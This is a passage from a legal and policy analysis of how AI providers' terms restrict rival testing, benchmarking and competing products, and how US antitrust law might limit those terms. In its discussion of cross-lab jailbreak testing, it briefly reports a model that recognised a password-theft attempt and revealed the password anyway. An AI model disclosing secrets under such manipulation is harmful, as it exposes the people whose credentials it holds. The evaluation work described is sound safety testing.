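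- A company that received a written warning and sold the model anyway could face much greater liability if something later went wrong.

Distillation alone is not a very convincing explanation, because the draft already restricted what each side could keep and offered access only to models the companies were selling to the public. Liability is more plausible. It would matter most for an unreleased model, but a company that kept selling a released model after a rival's warning would have a similar problem. All of this is speculation, and the deal may have failed for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of staff.

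In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that rival AI developers review each other's models before release, with governments stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He repeated the idea in September (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

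Testing before release would solve the problem of results that arrive too late, but it would also give each reviewer an early look at a competitor's product and a possible way to delay it. A company about to launch its own model would benefit from such a delay. The companies would therefore have to agree beforehand on someone independent to judge whether a reviewer's warning was justified. Ehsan also warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other in a way that keeps smaller ones out and does little for safety.

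### When testing becomes development

A lab with a new model almost ready for release might give it 500 programming problems and 200 dangerous requests, then run the same set on a rival's model through an ordinary API account. The lab's model might solve 310 of the problems, compared with 360 for the rival's, and answer 30 of the dangerous requests, compared with 8 for the rival's.

The lab can use these numbers in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. If a model that is better at programming is already on sale, releasing a slightly worse one probably won't help hackers much. But the coding team will treat the same result as a target, because their model needs to solve 50 more problems to catch up. The results on dangerous requests also matter for both safety and competition. They show that the model needs better safeguards, and a bank choosing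 between the two products might prefer the one with better safeguards.

Anyone drafting a rule could try to distinguish testing from development by the tester's purpose, the data the tester keeps, or how the tester later uses the results.

#### Purpose

A rule based on purpose would allow the comparison if the lab wanted to know whether its model was safe, and forbid it if the lab wanted to build a better product. This works in extreme cases. A lab can credibly claim to be testing if it wrote a test plan, registered an account in its own name and gave the results to its safety team, but not if it opened 500 accounts under false names.

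The lab in the example wants both things, though, and gets both from one run. Even a team that cares only about safety wants to make the model safer, which also makes it a better product. The provider cannot see anyone's motives, either. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use its services, when this helps it enforce its usage policy. But a lab's answer would probably come from its lawyers. The lab could also start with an honest safety purpose and find a commercial use for the scores a month later.

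#### The data kept

A provider can write a much clearer rule about data. For example, it could require the testing lab to delete the model's answers and keep only the scores, so that the lab has no text to train on. The draft agreement of 2026 apparently took this approach, with both sides promising to keep none of the other's data.

Deleting the answers makes distillation harder, but the lab can still use the scores as a target. It needs only one number, 360, to do that, and it could use a list of the problems the rival solved to decide where to concentrate its training. Scores can also be training material themselves, like the grades that DeepSeek allegedly got from Claude.

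The rule would also damage honest testing, because testers need the models' answers to find their own mistakes. On one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3, but they did about equally well once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. OpenAI could hardly have corrected for those errors if it had kept only the grades. It also published parts of Claude's reasoning, including a case where Opus 4 recognised an attempt to steal a password and then revealed the password anyway, which a score alone would have shown only as a failure.

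#### Later use

Providers mostly worry about what a competitor does with the results, so it might seem best to allow the comparison and restrict only how the competitor uses them. Under the strictest such restriction, the competitor could include the scores in its safety case but could not let them influence how it trains its models.

That would be absurd, because the lab has just learned that its model answers 30 dangerous requests while a competitor's answers only 8, and the rule would forbid it to act on this. An exception for safety fixes would help, but the lab and the provider would have to agree on what counts as one. OpenAI treats hallucination as a safety matter, and Anthropic probably wouldn't object to a rival's chatbot making fewer false statements, but a more accurate chatbot is also a stronger competitor. Even the approved joint evaluation had some bearing on development, since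 OpenAI said it had supported the company's existing research priorities, including work on reasoning, which improves a model's abilities as well as its safety.

Enforcement would be even harder, because the provider has to decide whether to allow access before the lab has used the results, and it can't observe what the lab does with them afterwards. The engineers also can't forget what they have learned. If they spend the next month improving their own model's programming ability, nobody outside the lab could tell whether the comparison was the reason.

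#### A narrower line

The most workable rule would let a lab compare its models with a rival's and use the scores however it liked, including as a target, but forbid it to train on the rival's answers or on grades that the rival's model produced. The lab could keep the answers for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to check its grading.

A detailed private comparison is often more useful to a competitor than a published score. But the competitor still has to pay for the research and training needed to close the gap, whereas a lab that distills the provider's model gets part of that work nearly free. A contract that stops competitors from trying to score better mainly protects the provider from the kind of pressure that DeWitt's benchmark put on database vendors.

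This line would settle only part of the August 2025 argument. It would protect OpenAI's comparisons, including those on creative writing, but it would not cover an engineer who used Claude Code to write GPT-5's training software. That case concerns ordinary product use, and the provider would need a separate rule for it.

### Permission or a standing exception

The joint evaluation depended on each company's permission, as did any access OpenAI kept after the cut-off. A provider could instead write a standing exception into its terms, letting any customer, including a competitor, test its released models without asking.

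Permission lets the provider know who is testing and stop a suspicious run quickly. The provider can also relax its safeguards for a tester it trusts, which it could never safely do for every customer. Without relaxed safeguards, the 2025 exercise would have been much less informative.

Requiring permission lets a competitor decide whether its model is tested. It can withdraw access when a comparison matters most, and OpenAI lost its access just before a major launch. A tester who hopes to be invited back next year may also soften a bad result. A developer worried about liability can refuse the test to avoid receiving a written warning. The requirement also favours companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which could each offer a leading model in return, over a start-up that has only a small one.

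A standing exception for competitors would avoid much of this. AI developers could let rivals test their models if the rivals allow testing in return, as Amazon's cloud terms require, don't train on the answers, and test from accounts in their own names. Wong's remark that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API shows that OpenAI already expected some reciprocity, but it did not oblige Anthropic to reciprocate.

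A developer could claim to be testing a model while distilling it. Limiting the number of requests would help a little, but no limit would both allow serious testing and rule out all distillation. Running a 500-problem benchmark ten times takes 5,000 requests, and distillation can work with fewer. The provider would still have to watch for suspicious patterns and would sometimes suspend an honest tester by mistake.

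An exception would also give a competitor little protection if the provider could still end the contract, as Anthropic can on 30 days' notice. The competitor would also need a promise that the provider would not close its account because of tests that met the conditions, similar to the safe harbour researchers have asked for.

A standing exception makes sense for tests of released models with their normal safeguards, because the provider already sells that access to almost anyone. Tests of unreleased models, or with relaxed safeguards, are risky enough that the provider should be able to choose the tester. OpenAI's comparisons in 2025, as WIRED described them, would mostly have fallen under the exception.

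Competitors might find it easier to agree on common rules than to negotiate in pairs. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information about serious risks.

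Such a body could write a standard testing exception and appoint someone to settle disputes, so that the company whose model was being tested would no longer decide them. Its rules would presumably bind only its members, so a small developer outside it that wanted to compare its model with Claude would still depend on Anthropic's terms.

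## Antitrust limits on the terms themselves

A developer that wants to compare its model with Claude, or a start-up that wants to sell a product built on Claude, could argue that Anthropic's terms break antitrust law. Copyright preemption depends largely on who owns the outputs, while an antitrust claim depends on whether a term harms competition. Antitrust law can therefore apply to benchmark restrictions, which have little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley list antitrust law among the doctrines that may make terms constraining competition unenforceable.

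The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody. For example, a baker who promises Friday's bread to one café can't sell it to another. So courts have long read the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. *Antitrust Law* (Cross, 2021), a guide for federal judges, reduces a Section 1 case to two questions: whether independent businesses made an agreement, and whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

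### Why standard terms count as an agreement

A trial judge in California once held that Section 1 did not cover a contract the customer could not negotiate. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, had sued Apple over its terms for developers of iPhone apps, who had to sell through Apple's store and use its payment system, usually for a 30% commission.

In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected the trial judge's view, although Epic lost its Section 1 claim on other grounds. The court held that the Act covers every contract, including one that a party accepts reluctantly. It added that exempting such contracts would take a defence away from the customers who most need it, because powerful firms are the ones able to dictate terms.

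A customer who clicks to accept a provider's terms has made an agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers. If the provider sued for breach, the customer could argue that the term was illegal. The customer could also sue first and claim three times its losses. Closing an account is harder to challenge, because a provider can do that without an agreement, and the law on monopolies mostly governs decisions a company makes alone.

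### The steps of the rule of reason

Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing between rivals. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which means examining the agreement's actual effect on competition. They almost always apply this rule to terms that a supplier imposes on its customers, which are called vertical restraints because the firms are at different levels of distribution.

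The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018) sets out the steps:

1. The challenger must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition, and so consumers, in a relevant market.
2. The defendant must then show that the restraint has some benefit for competition.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the defendant could reasonably get the same benefit in a way that harms competition less.

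If the challenger fails to show a better alternative, the Ninth Circuit adds a final step and weighs the harm against the benefit. Few cases get that far. Courts decided 90% of these cases on whether the challenger had proved harm, according to a figure that the Supreme Court took from an outside brief in 2021 and that Cross repeats.

A challenger can prove harm directly, with evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality. It can also prove harm indirectly, by proving that the defendant has market power and offering some evidence that the restraint harms competition. Market power is the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output.

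American Express barred shops from encouraging customers to pay with a different credit card. The federal government and several states sued in 2010 and argued that they didn't need to define a market because they could point to actual harm, the higher fees shops paid. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that vertical restraints often pose no risk to competition unless the firm has market power, which a court can't assess without first defining the market.

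The Court then treated shops and cardholders as parts of a single market, because every card payment needs both, and held that higher fees for shops did not by themselves prove harm. This part should matter less for AI, since a company selling API access deals mainly with one group of buyers. But anyone challenging a provider's terms will still have to define a market.

### Defining a market for AI models

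A market contains the products that buyers would readily substitute for one another. To define a market, economists imagine that one firm controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether that firm could profitably raise the price slightly, often by 5%. If too many buyers would switch to products outside the proposed market, it is too narrow.

Suppose one firm controls all the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It sells 1,000 units of use at $100 each, and each costs $40 to supply, so its profit is $60,000. If it raised the price to $105, it would make $65 a unit and would need to sell about 923 units to earn the same profit. If it lost more than 77 units of sales to downloadable models, the increase would reduce its profit, and those models would belong in the market too.

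The evidence is mixed. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in its report *2026* (2026) that open models accounted for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026) gives the report's average prices in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*: about $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Customers who pay five times as much presumably don't regard the two as equivalent, which supports defining the market as closed models alone. But open models had only 11% of usage a year earlier, so some customers seem willing to use them instead.

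Courts could also define the market more broadly or narrowly. Berin, Suzor and Cerione ask in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* whether courts will treat models, chips and cloud services as separate markets or as one. A company that makes coding software might propose a market for coding models, where market shares could be quite different.

A customer that has built its product around Claude might argue that Claude is a market of its own. Epic made a similar argument about iPhone apps and failed. The Ninth Circuit requires proof that buyers generally did not know about the restriction when they chose the product, could not easily work out its long-term cost, and would find it expensive to switch.

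Switching between models can take considerable work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. But 47% of all respondents said their company had made such a change, so the extra work evidently doesn't prevent every customer from switching. Customers could also have read the ban before they signed up. A start-up whose provider entered its market later has a slightly better argument, since it could hardly have known when it signed up that the ban would apply to its product.

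### What market shares prove

Brookings calls the market for general-purpose models an oligopoly and cites Menlo's end-of-2025 estimates of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about its ranking. In its report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Menlo says it asked companies how much of their AI work used each model, weighted the answers by each company's scale, and checked the results against published financial figures, so the shares are estimates of spending rather than audited sales.

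Menlo's November 2026 report puts Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, but other surveys rank them differently. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports a survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that OpenAI had 56% of their companies' model spending. Both firms own part of the company their survey ranked first. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a third ranking, for the platforms that businesses mainly use to build AI agents.

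The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that it is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share, so a market with one firm scores 10,000. In Menlo's 2025 figures, the three largest firms alone contribute 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

| What the survey measured | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Sum of the three squares |
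|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model APIs, 2025, Tully and colleagues | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 |
| The same, September 2026, Menlo Ventures | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 |
| Shares that information chiefs predicted for 2026, EMARKETER | 18% | 53% | 18% | 3,457 |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026, Marshall | 11% | 33% | 24% | 1,786 |

American merger guidelines issued in 2023 presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The previous threshold was 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The HHIs in the first three rows are well above both thresholds. The last would probably also exceed 1,800 if it included the platforms that the remaining third of businesses chose.

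These thresholds are for mergers, though. The U.S. Department of Justice calculates a merger's effect on the index as twice the product of the two firms' shares. If OpenAI bought Google's model business, the index would rise by 2 × 31 × 9 = 558, based on Menlo's 2026 market share figures. Adding a benchmark restriction to OpenAI's terms wouldn't change the index, because a contract term doesn't combine two firms.

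A high score also doesn't show which firm has market power. The market scores over 4,000 on Menlo's figures, but Google has only 9% of it and could hardly raise prices without losing customers to the other two firms.

The shares also change quickly. Menlo's estimate for Anthropic rose from 12% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while its estimate for Google fell by more than half in a year. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from customers of the finance company Ramp. In October 2026, 6.3% of those customers paid the maker of Grok, up from 4.1% a month earlier, while 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Many businesses pay more than one provider, so these percentages aren't market shares, but they show a new competitor gaining customers fast.

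Concentration is therefore useful mainly as a warning that customers have few alternatives. To prove market power, a challenger would also need to show that new firms can't easily enter and that customers can't easily leave.

### Competitive-use bans

The start-up with the contract-review tool would probably have its best case against Anthropic, whose ban covers competing products as well as models. If a court accepted Menlo's 55%, the start-up could point to Epic's case, where Apple's 52% to 57% share of mobile-game transactions, together with barriers to entry, supported a finding of market power. It could argue that the expense of building a leading model is also a barrier to entry. Brookings cites an estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026, and notes that even Apple chose to use Google's model rather than build its own. If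 the court instead accepted the 11% from the survey of agent platforms, the case would almost certainly fail.

OpenAI's 31% share would be a weak basis for a similar case. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a hospital with about 30% of local patients did not have enough market power for its terms to be automatically illegal.

The start-up would still have to prove harm. Suppose tools built on Claude make up half of contract-review software sales, and Anthropic enforces its ban against all of them when it launches its own tool. If their makers can't change models, law firms lose those options and Anthropic can charge more. If the makers can move to OpenAI or Google in six weeks, most of the harm soon disappears. OpenAI's and Google's API terms make such a move easier because they ban only competing models, which would help Anthropic argue that its own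 broader ban does little damage.

A rival model developer would have more difficulty proving harm. The ban raises its costs by denying it a cheap source of training data, but it can still hire people to write examples, license data or use the outputs of models whose licences allow this. It can also build a competing model without using Claude.

A provider would point out that the industry is growing and prices are falling. Menlo estimates that businesses' annual spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 21% in a month. The Supreme Court gave weight to similar evidence in the American Express case, where card transactions had grown 30% in five years. The Ninth Circuit has since said that a challenger can prove harm even if output is rising. A start-up could argue that prices would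 have fallen faster without the ban, but that would be hard to prove.

#### The provider's justifications

If the start-up did prove harm, Anthropic would argue that the ban protects its investment. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar justification from Apple, which wanted payment for developers' use of its intellectual property. An AI provider probably has no copyright in its outputs, so it couldn't make exactly the same argument. It could still argue that the ban stops competitors from free-riding on its investment, but that justifies a ban on distillation much better than a ban on products like the start-up's.

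The safety justification also has limits. Apple's argument that its restrictions protected users' security and privacy succeeded because iPhone buyers wanted those features. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad.

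A provider that defends its ban by saying rivals would release unsafe copies risks making an argument similar to the engineers'. The ban also doesn't obviously make Claude safer for paying customers, which would be the closest equivalent of Apple's argument.

#### A narrower ban

The start-up could then propose a less restrictive term that bars customers from training competing models on the outputs but lets them build competing products. OpenAI's business agreement already does roughly this.

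The Ninth Circuit requires an alternative to be "virtually as effective" as the existing restriction, without costing significantly more, and courts give companies a lot of leeway in their business decisions. Epic failed partly because it never explained how Apple would get paid under its proposal. The start-up could be much more specific, because it would propose a clause that a direct competitor already uses.

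A good substitute for the ban on distillation is harder to find, because limits on requests wouldn't reliably prevent it. A court that reached this stage would probably uphold a ban on using distillation to build a competing model, but have serious doubts about a ban on competing products. The start-up would more likely lose earlier, because it couldn't prove market power or lasting harm.

The position is a little different if the customer is a rival such as OpenAI, because its promise to Anthropic not to use Claude to build a competing model is partly an agreement between competitors. Courts still apply the rule of reason if such a promise is reasonably necessary to a legitimate deal. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), where a staffing agency had supplied nurses through a larger rival and promised not to poach the rival's staff.

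### Benchmark restrictions

Antitrust law treats suppressing truthful information as a possible harm to competition, because buyers can't choose the better product if they can't find out which one it is. However, the leading cases concern agreements between rivals.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The federation included nearly all the dentists in one area and almost 70% in another. The Supreme Court condemned the agreement without a detailed study of the market.

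The Court was more cautious in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association had restricted how its members advertised their prices and quality, and the FTC said this kept useful, truthful information from patients. The appeals court upheld the FTC's decision after a "quick look", a shortened rule of reason for restraints that are obviously harmful. The Supreme Court held that the restrictions needed a fuller analysis because patients find it hard to judge dental work, so the restrictions might have protected them from misleading claims. Cross explains that the Court wanted the amount of proof to vary with the circumstances and would not assume harm where those were complex.

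*1-800 Contacts v. FTC* (2021) made such cases even harder. 1-800 Contacts, an online contact lens seller, had agreed with competitors, mostly to settle trademark disputes, not to advertise to people searching for each other's names. Someone who searched for 1-800 Contacts was therefore less likely to see an advertisement for a cheaper seller. The FTC ruled that the agreements were illegal, but the Second Circuit overturned its decision. The court said the agreements needed a full rule-of-reason analysis and accepted trademark protection as a valid justification. It also found that the FTC had not proved that prices rose or that a less restrictive agreement would have worked.

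#### A supplier's own ban

Luma's and Cognition's benchmark restrictions are vertical restraints, agreed between a supplier and its customers, which makes them harder to challenge than the dentists' agreement about X-rays. In a footnote to its American Express decision, the Supreme Court said it hadn't needed to define the market precisely in the dentists' case because competitors had agreed not to compete in some way, but that vertical restraints were different.

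Cognition is probably too small to have market power. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI coding software, including $24 billion on the large AI developers' own coding agents. Cognition shares the remaining $10 billion with Cursor and many others, and even all of it would be only 29% of the market. Cross notes that a court can sometimes clear a restraint quickly if the defendant's market share is very low.

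The companies most clearly known to restrict benchmarks are probably too small for Section 1 to matter, while the two that lead in Menlo's figures don't list such a restriction. If Anthropic added Luma's clause to its terms, a challenger with good evidence of Anthropic's market power would have a reasonable case. The challenger could argue that buyers would choose worse models and that Anthropic would have less reason to fix weaknesses. DeWitt's account of how database vendors responded to his benchmark would support this argument, although it comes from only one person and concerns a different industry.

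Anthropic could reply that it was protecting buyers from misleading tests. *California Dental* supports this argument, because many buyers can't judge a benchmark any better than patients can judge dental work. But IBM and Snowflake have both allowed customers to publish results if they disclose their methods, which is strong evidence that a less restrictive term works. The challenger would therefore have a stronger case on this question than on market power.

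#### A pact between providers

An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ban published comparisons would carry far more legal risk. By Menlo's count, the three receive 95% of business spending on model APIs, so buyers would have few other suppliers. A court might well not need a precise market definition. The companies could cite *California Dental* to ask for a full analysis, but they would have to show that the agreement addressed misleading tests and didn't just hide bad results.

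The same law would apply to common rules written by the standards body the three companies are planning. A rule requiring testers to publish their methods would give buyers more information and should carry fairly low antitrust risk, but requiring testers to get the developer's approval would be much riskier.

Rivals can sometimes justify smaller restrictions as part of a useful joint project. For example, two companies that test each other's models might agree that each may remove trade secrets from the other's report. This withholds some information, but without that protection they might not have run the tests at all. If providers adopt the same restriction independently, a court cannot treat their terms as a pact, because Section 1 requires an agreement between them.

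### California's section 16600

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California and choose its law for their standard American contracts. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Read literally, the section could invalidate a promise not to build a competing AI product.

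The state's courts do read it almost literally for employees. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an accountant's promise not to serve certain clients after leaving the firm, without asking whether the promise was reasonable.

The California Supreme Court took a different approach to contracts between businesses in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020). Ixchel was working with Forward Pharma on a drug for a rare nerve disease. Forward then settled a patent dispute with Biogen, which sold a drug with the same active ingredient, and agreed in the settlement to stop that work. Ixchel argued that this agreement was void under section 16600. The court held that the rule of reason applies to such restraints, partly because a stricter reading could invalidate many ordinary business deals, such as franchises and exclusive supply contracts.

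A company that challenges a competitive-use ban under section 16600 therefore faces much the same question as under the Sherman Act, namely whether the ban harms competition more than it helps. The provider can also point out that the customer is free to build any AI it likes, as long as it doesn't use the provider's model. That is a smaller restriction than Forward accepted when it gave up the project entirely.

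An individual might have a stronger argument than a business. *Ixchel* concerned two businesses, so a freelance programmer who accepted a provider's consumer terms could argue that the stricter rule in *Edwards* still protects her right to work in her trade. The provider would reply that she is a customer, not an employee, and has lost the use of only one tool. Neither decision clearly settles the question.

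### The 1995 Microsoft decree

Evaluators who test unreleased models usually have to accept confidentiality terms, and there is a precedent for limiting such terms on antitrust grounds. In July 1994 the US Justice Department sued Microsoft, mainly over its licences with computer manufacturers. The department also objected to the non-disclosure agreements that software companies had to sign to test the version of Windows that became Windows 95. It said the agreements were so broad and lasted so long that they could discourage developers from writing programs for competing operating systems.

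Microsoft settled, and a court approved the consent decree in August 1995. The decree limited Microsoft's agreements with testers in two ways:

- Confidentiality had to end when Microsoft released the product commercially, when it authorised an earlier public disclosure of the information, or one year after the tester received it, whichever came first.
- Microsoft could not stop testers from developing software for competing operating systems, provided that they didn't use or disclose its proprietary information in doing so.

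Similar limits would help AI evaluators. A rule like Microsoft's would end an evaluator's confidentiality duties within a year, whereas those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts can last two years or longer. Developers also couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator's staff from testing a rival's model, as long as the staff kept the first developer's secrets.

The Microsoft decree is more useful as a model for negotiators than as a legal threat, because no AI developer has to follow it. It bound only Microsoft, expired in 2002, and came from a settlement, so no court had decided that the agreements were illegal. Microsoft also dominated personal-computer operating systems far more than any company dominates AI models. A short time limit could be risky for AI, since a transcript that shows how to defeat a model's safeguards may still be dangerous a year later.

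### Antitrust agencies and AI terms

No American antitrust agency appears to have filed a complaint against an AI provider over a competitive-use ban or a benchmark restriction. In July 2024 the FTC, the Justice Department and their British and European Union counterparts warned in a joint statement on competition in AI that powerful firms might exclude rivals. The agencies favoured fair dealing, products that work together, and choice for customers, but did not single out either kind of term.

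The 2023 merger guidelines come somewhat closer. Berin and colleagues quote the guidelines' warning about a merger that creates a firm able to "limit access to products or services that its rivals use to compete". This describes Anthropic's position towards makers of coding tools quite well, but the guidelines are about mergers, and Anthropic doesn't need one to enforce its terms.

The AI lawsuits that Berin and colleagues discuss concern other arrangements. In October 2025, for example, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, claiming that its exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI had restricted the supply of computing power and raised the price of ChatGPT. In the government's case over Google's search monopoly, the judge rejected the harshest penalties in September 2025, partly because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search developer had been in decades.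 A provider defending its terms could use the same reasoning to argue that the industry is already competitive enough.

New York's lawsuit against Network Associates is still the closest example of a government challenging a benchmark restriction. It relied on laws against deception, so the state did not have to define a market or prove that the company had power in one, which are the hardest parts of an antitrust case. An attorney general who objected to Luma's or Cognition's clause would probably look first for a consumer-protection claim for the same reason.

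## Antitrust limits on cutting off rivals and on matching terms

Since a provider usually closes an account without coordinating with other companies, a rival that loses access would have to rely on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to. Having a monopoly is legal, but a company breaks Section 2 if it has monopoly power, a stronger form of market power, and gains or keeps it by shutting out rivals instead of by selling a better product.

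Even a monopolist can generally choose its customers. American courts have made a small exception, and a company that lost access to an AI model would have to show that its case falls within it.

### A ski pass and a telephone network

For years, skiers in Aspen, Colorado, could buy one pass that covered all four local ski areas. Ski Co. owned three of them, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. Slawson recounts in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that after Ski Co. pulled out of the shared pass, Highlands tried to put together its own, but Ski Co. refused to sell Highlands lift tickets or accept vouchers it could have exchanged for their full value in cash. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

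The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). Aspen Skiing had given up sales it could have made at its normal price, and the jury could reasonably conclude that it did so to weaken a smaller competitor.

The Court was much less sympathetic in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon, New York's local telephone company, to share its network with new competitors. A law firm that bought its phone service from one of those competitors sued, alleging that Verizon had deliberately handled the competitors' orders badly. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2 liability. Ski Co. had ended an arrangement it entered voluntarily, whereas Verizon had shared its network only because the law required it to.

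The Court also explained why it disliked forced sharing. Companies may invest less if they have to share the results, judges are badly placed to set prices and terms, and making rivals negotiate could help them collude.

### Applying the exception to AI models

In 2021 a federal judge in Washington rejected the FTC's claim that Facebook had illegally kept competing apps off its platform. Slawson sets out the three conditions that the judge drew from *Aspen Skiing* and later cases:

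1. The monopolist had previously dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
2. It still sells the same product to similar customers.
3. It gave up short-term profit to harm competition, and not for a valid business purpose.

A rival that has never had an account does not meet the first condition, so a provider takes less legal risk by refusing competitors from the start than by cutting them off later. OpenAI and Windsurf probably met the first two conditions when Anthropic cut off their access to Claude, since both already used the API and Anthropic kept selling it to others.

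The third condition is much harder to meet. Suppose a coding start-up pays a provider $1 million a month for access that costs $400,000 to supply. If the provider has spare capacity and cuts the start-up off, it gives up $600,000 a month in profit, and a court might ask why. But if the provider is short of chips and other customers are waiting to buy the same capacity at the same price, it loses almost nothing.

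Anthropic cited a shortage of capacity when it cut off Windsurf, and it accused OpenAI of breaking its terms. Either explanation would probably be enough to defeat an antitrust claim. The judge in the Facebook case said that harming a rival must be the only conceivable reason for the refusal, and the Ninth Circuit used nearly the same words in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Slawson, whose main concern is cloud companies withholding computing power from rivals, thinks a company could win by showing that it used the capacity to improve its own model, even slightly. A provider that moved capacity to its own coding tool could make much the same argument.

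A provider would face a greater antitrust risk if it punished customers for buying from someone else. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper that reached almost every family in town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolise. An AI provider would be doing something similar if it threatened to cut off customers who also used a rival's model, but none of the competitive-use bans does this.

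### Whether any provider has monopoly power

These limits matter only if the provider is a monopolist or close to becoming one. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought a 90% market share was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough. The Ninth Circuit generally looks for about 65%.

Menlo's estimate of 55% for Anthropic falls short of that. In Epic's case against Apple, the trial judge found that Apple had a similar share of mobile-game transactions but declined to call it a monopolist. A claim of attempted monopolisation is more realistic, because the Ninth Circuit has said that 44% can be enough if barriers to entry are high. But the challenger would also have to prove that the provider specifically intended to control prices or destroy competition, and would have to overcome *Trinko*.

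Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that leading companies in digital markets often lose their positions suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. He is discussing partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies rather than cutting off rivals, but his point weakens any claim that today's leading model developer has lasting market power.

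Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) reply in *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report, that frequent changes of leader could produce a "serial monopoly". Each company would dominate for the few months it had the best model, and could do lasting damage in that time. This describes the risk to a start-up well, since it might not survive six months without the model its customers want. But such brief dominance is a poor basis for a Section 2 case. The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020 and lost at trial almost five years later, in November 2025, when the judge found that competition from TikTok and YouTube had left the company, by then called Meta, without a monopoly.

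### Competing with your own supplier

Brookings argued in March 2026 that current American law would probably not protect app developers from their model providers. It reasoned that if the leading models are becoming interchangeable, providers can't charge much for them and need income from applications to pay for their data centres. That brings them into competition with their own customers. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell software and information to those professions, fell sharply.

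A company that sells its competitors something they depend on may be tempted to give them worse service or cut them off. Brookings says each major provider has a policy that lets it disconnect competing app developers. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's terms, but it overstates OpenAI's and Google's API terms, which restrict building competing models, because many app developers never build a model of their own.

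Brookings also says a cut-off might not work, mainly because the customer can switch to another supplier. It judged the newest OpenAI and Google models about as good for coding as Anthropic's. If all three companies shut out competing apps, a developer could still use an open-weight model from China, such as Zhipu's GLM-5, at a much lower price. Brookings quotes the investor Martin Casado, who estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking his firm's money was using a Chinese open model. That is one investor's impression of very young companies, and Brookings adds that in-house developers at large companies make little use of these models.

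The two halves of this argument are in some tension. As models become more interchangeable, providers feel more pressure to sell applications, but one provider's refusal to serve a customer matters less. A cut-off does the most harm when one model is clearly better at a particular job, which is also when its provider has the least need to compete with its customers.

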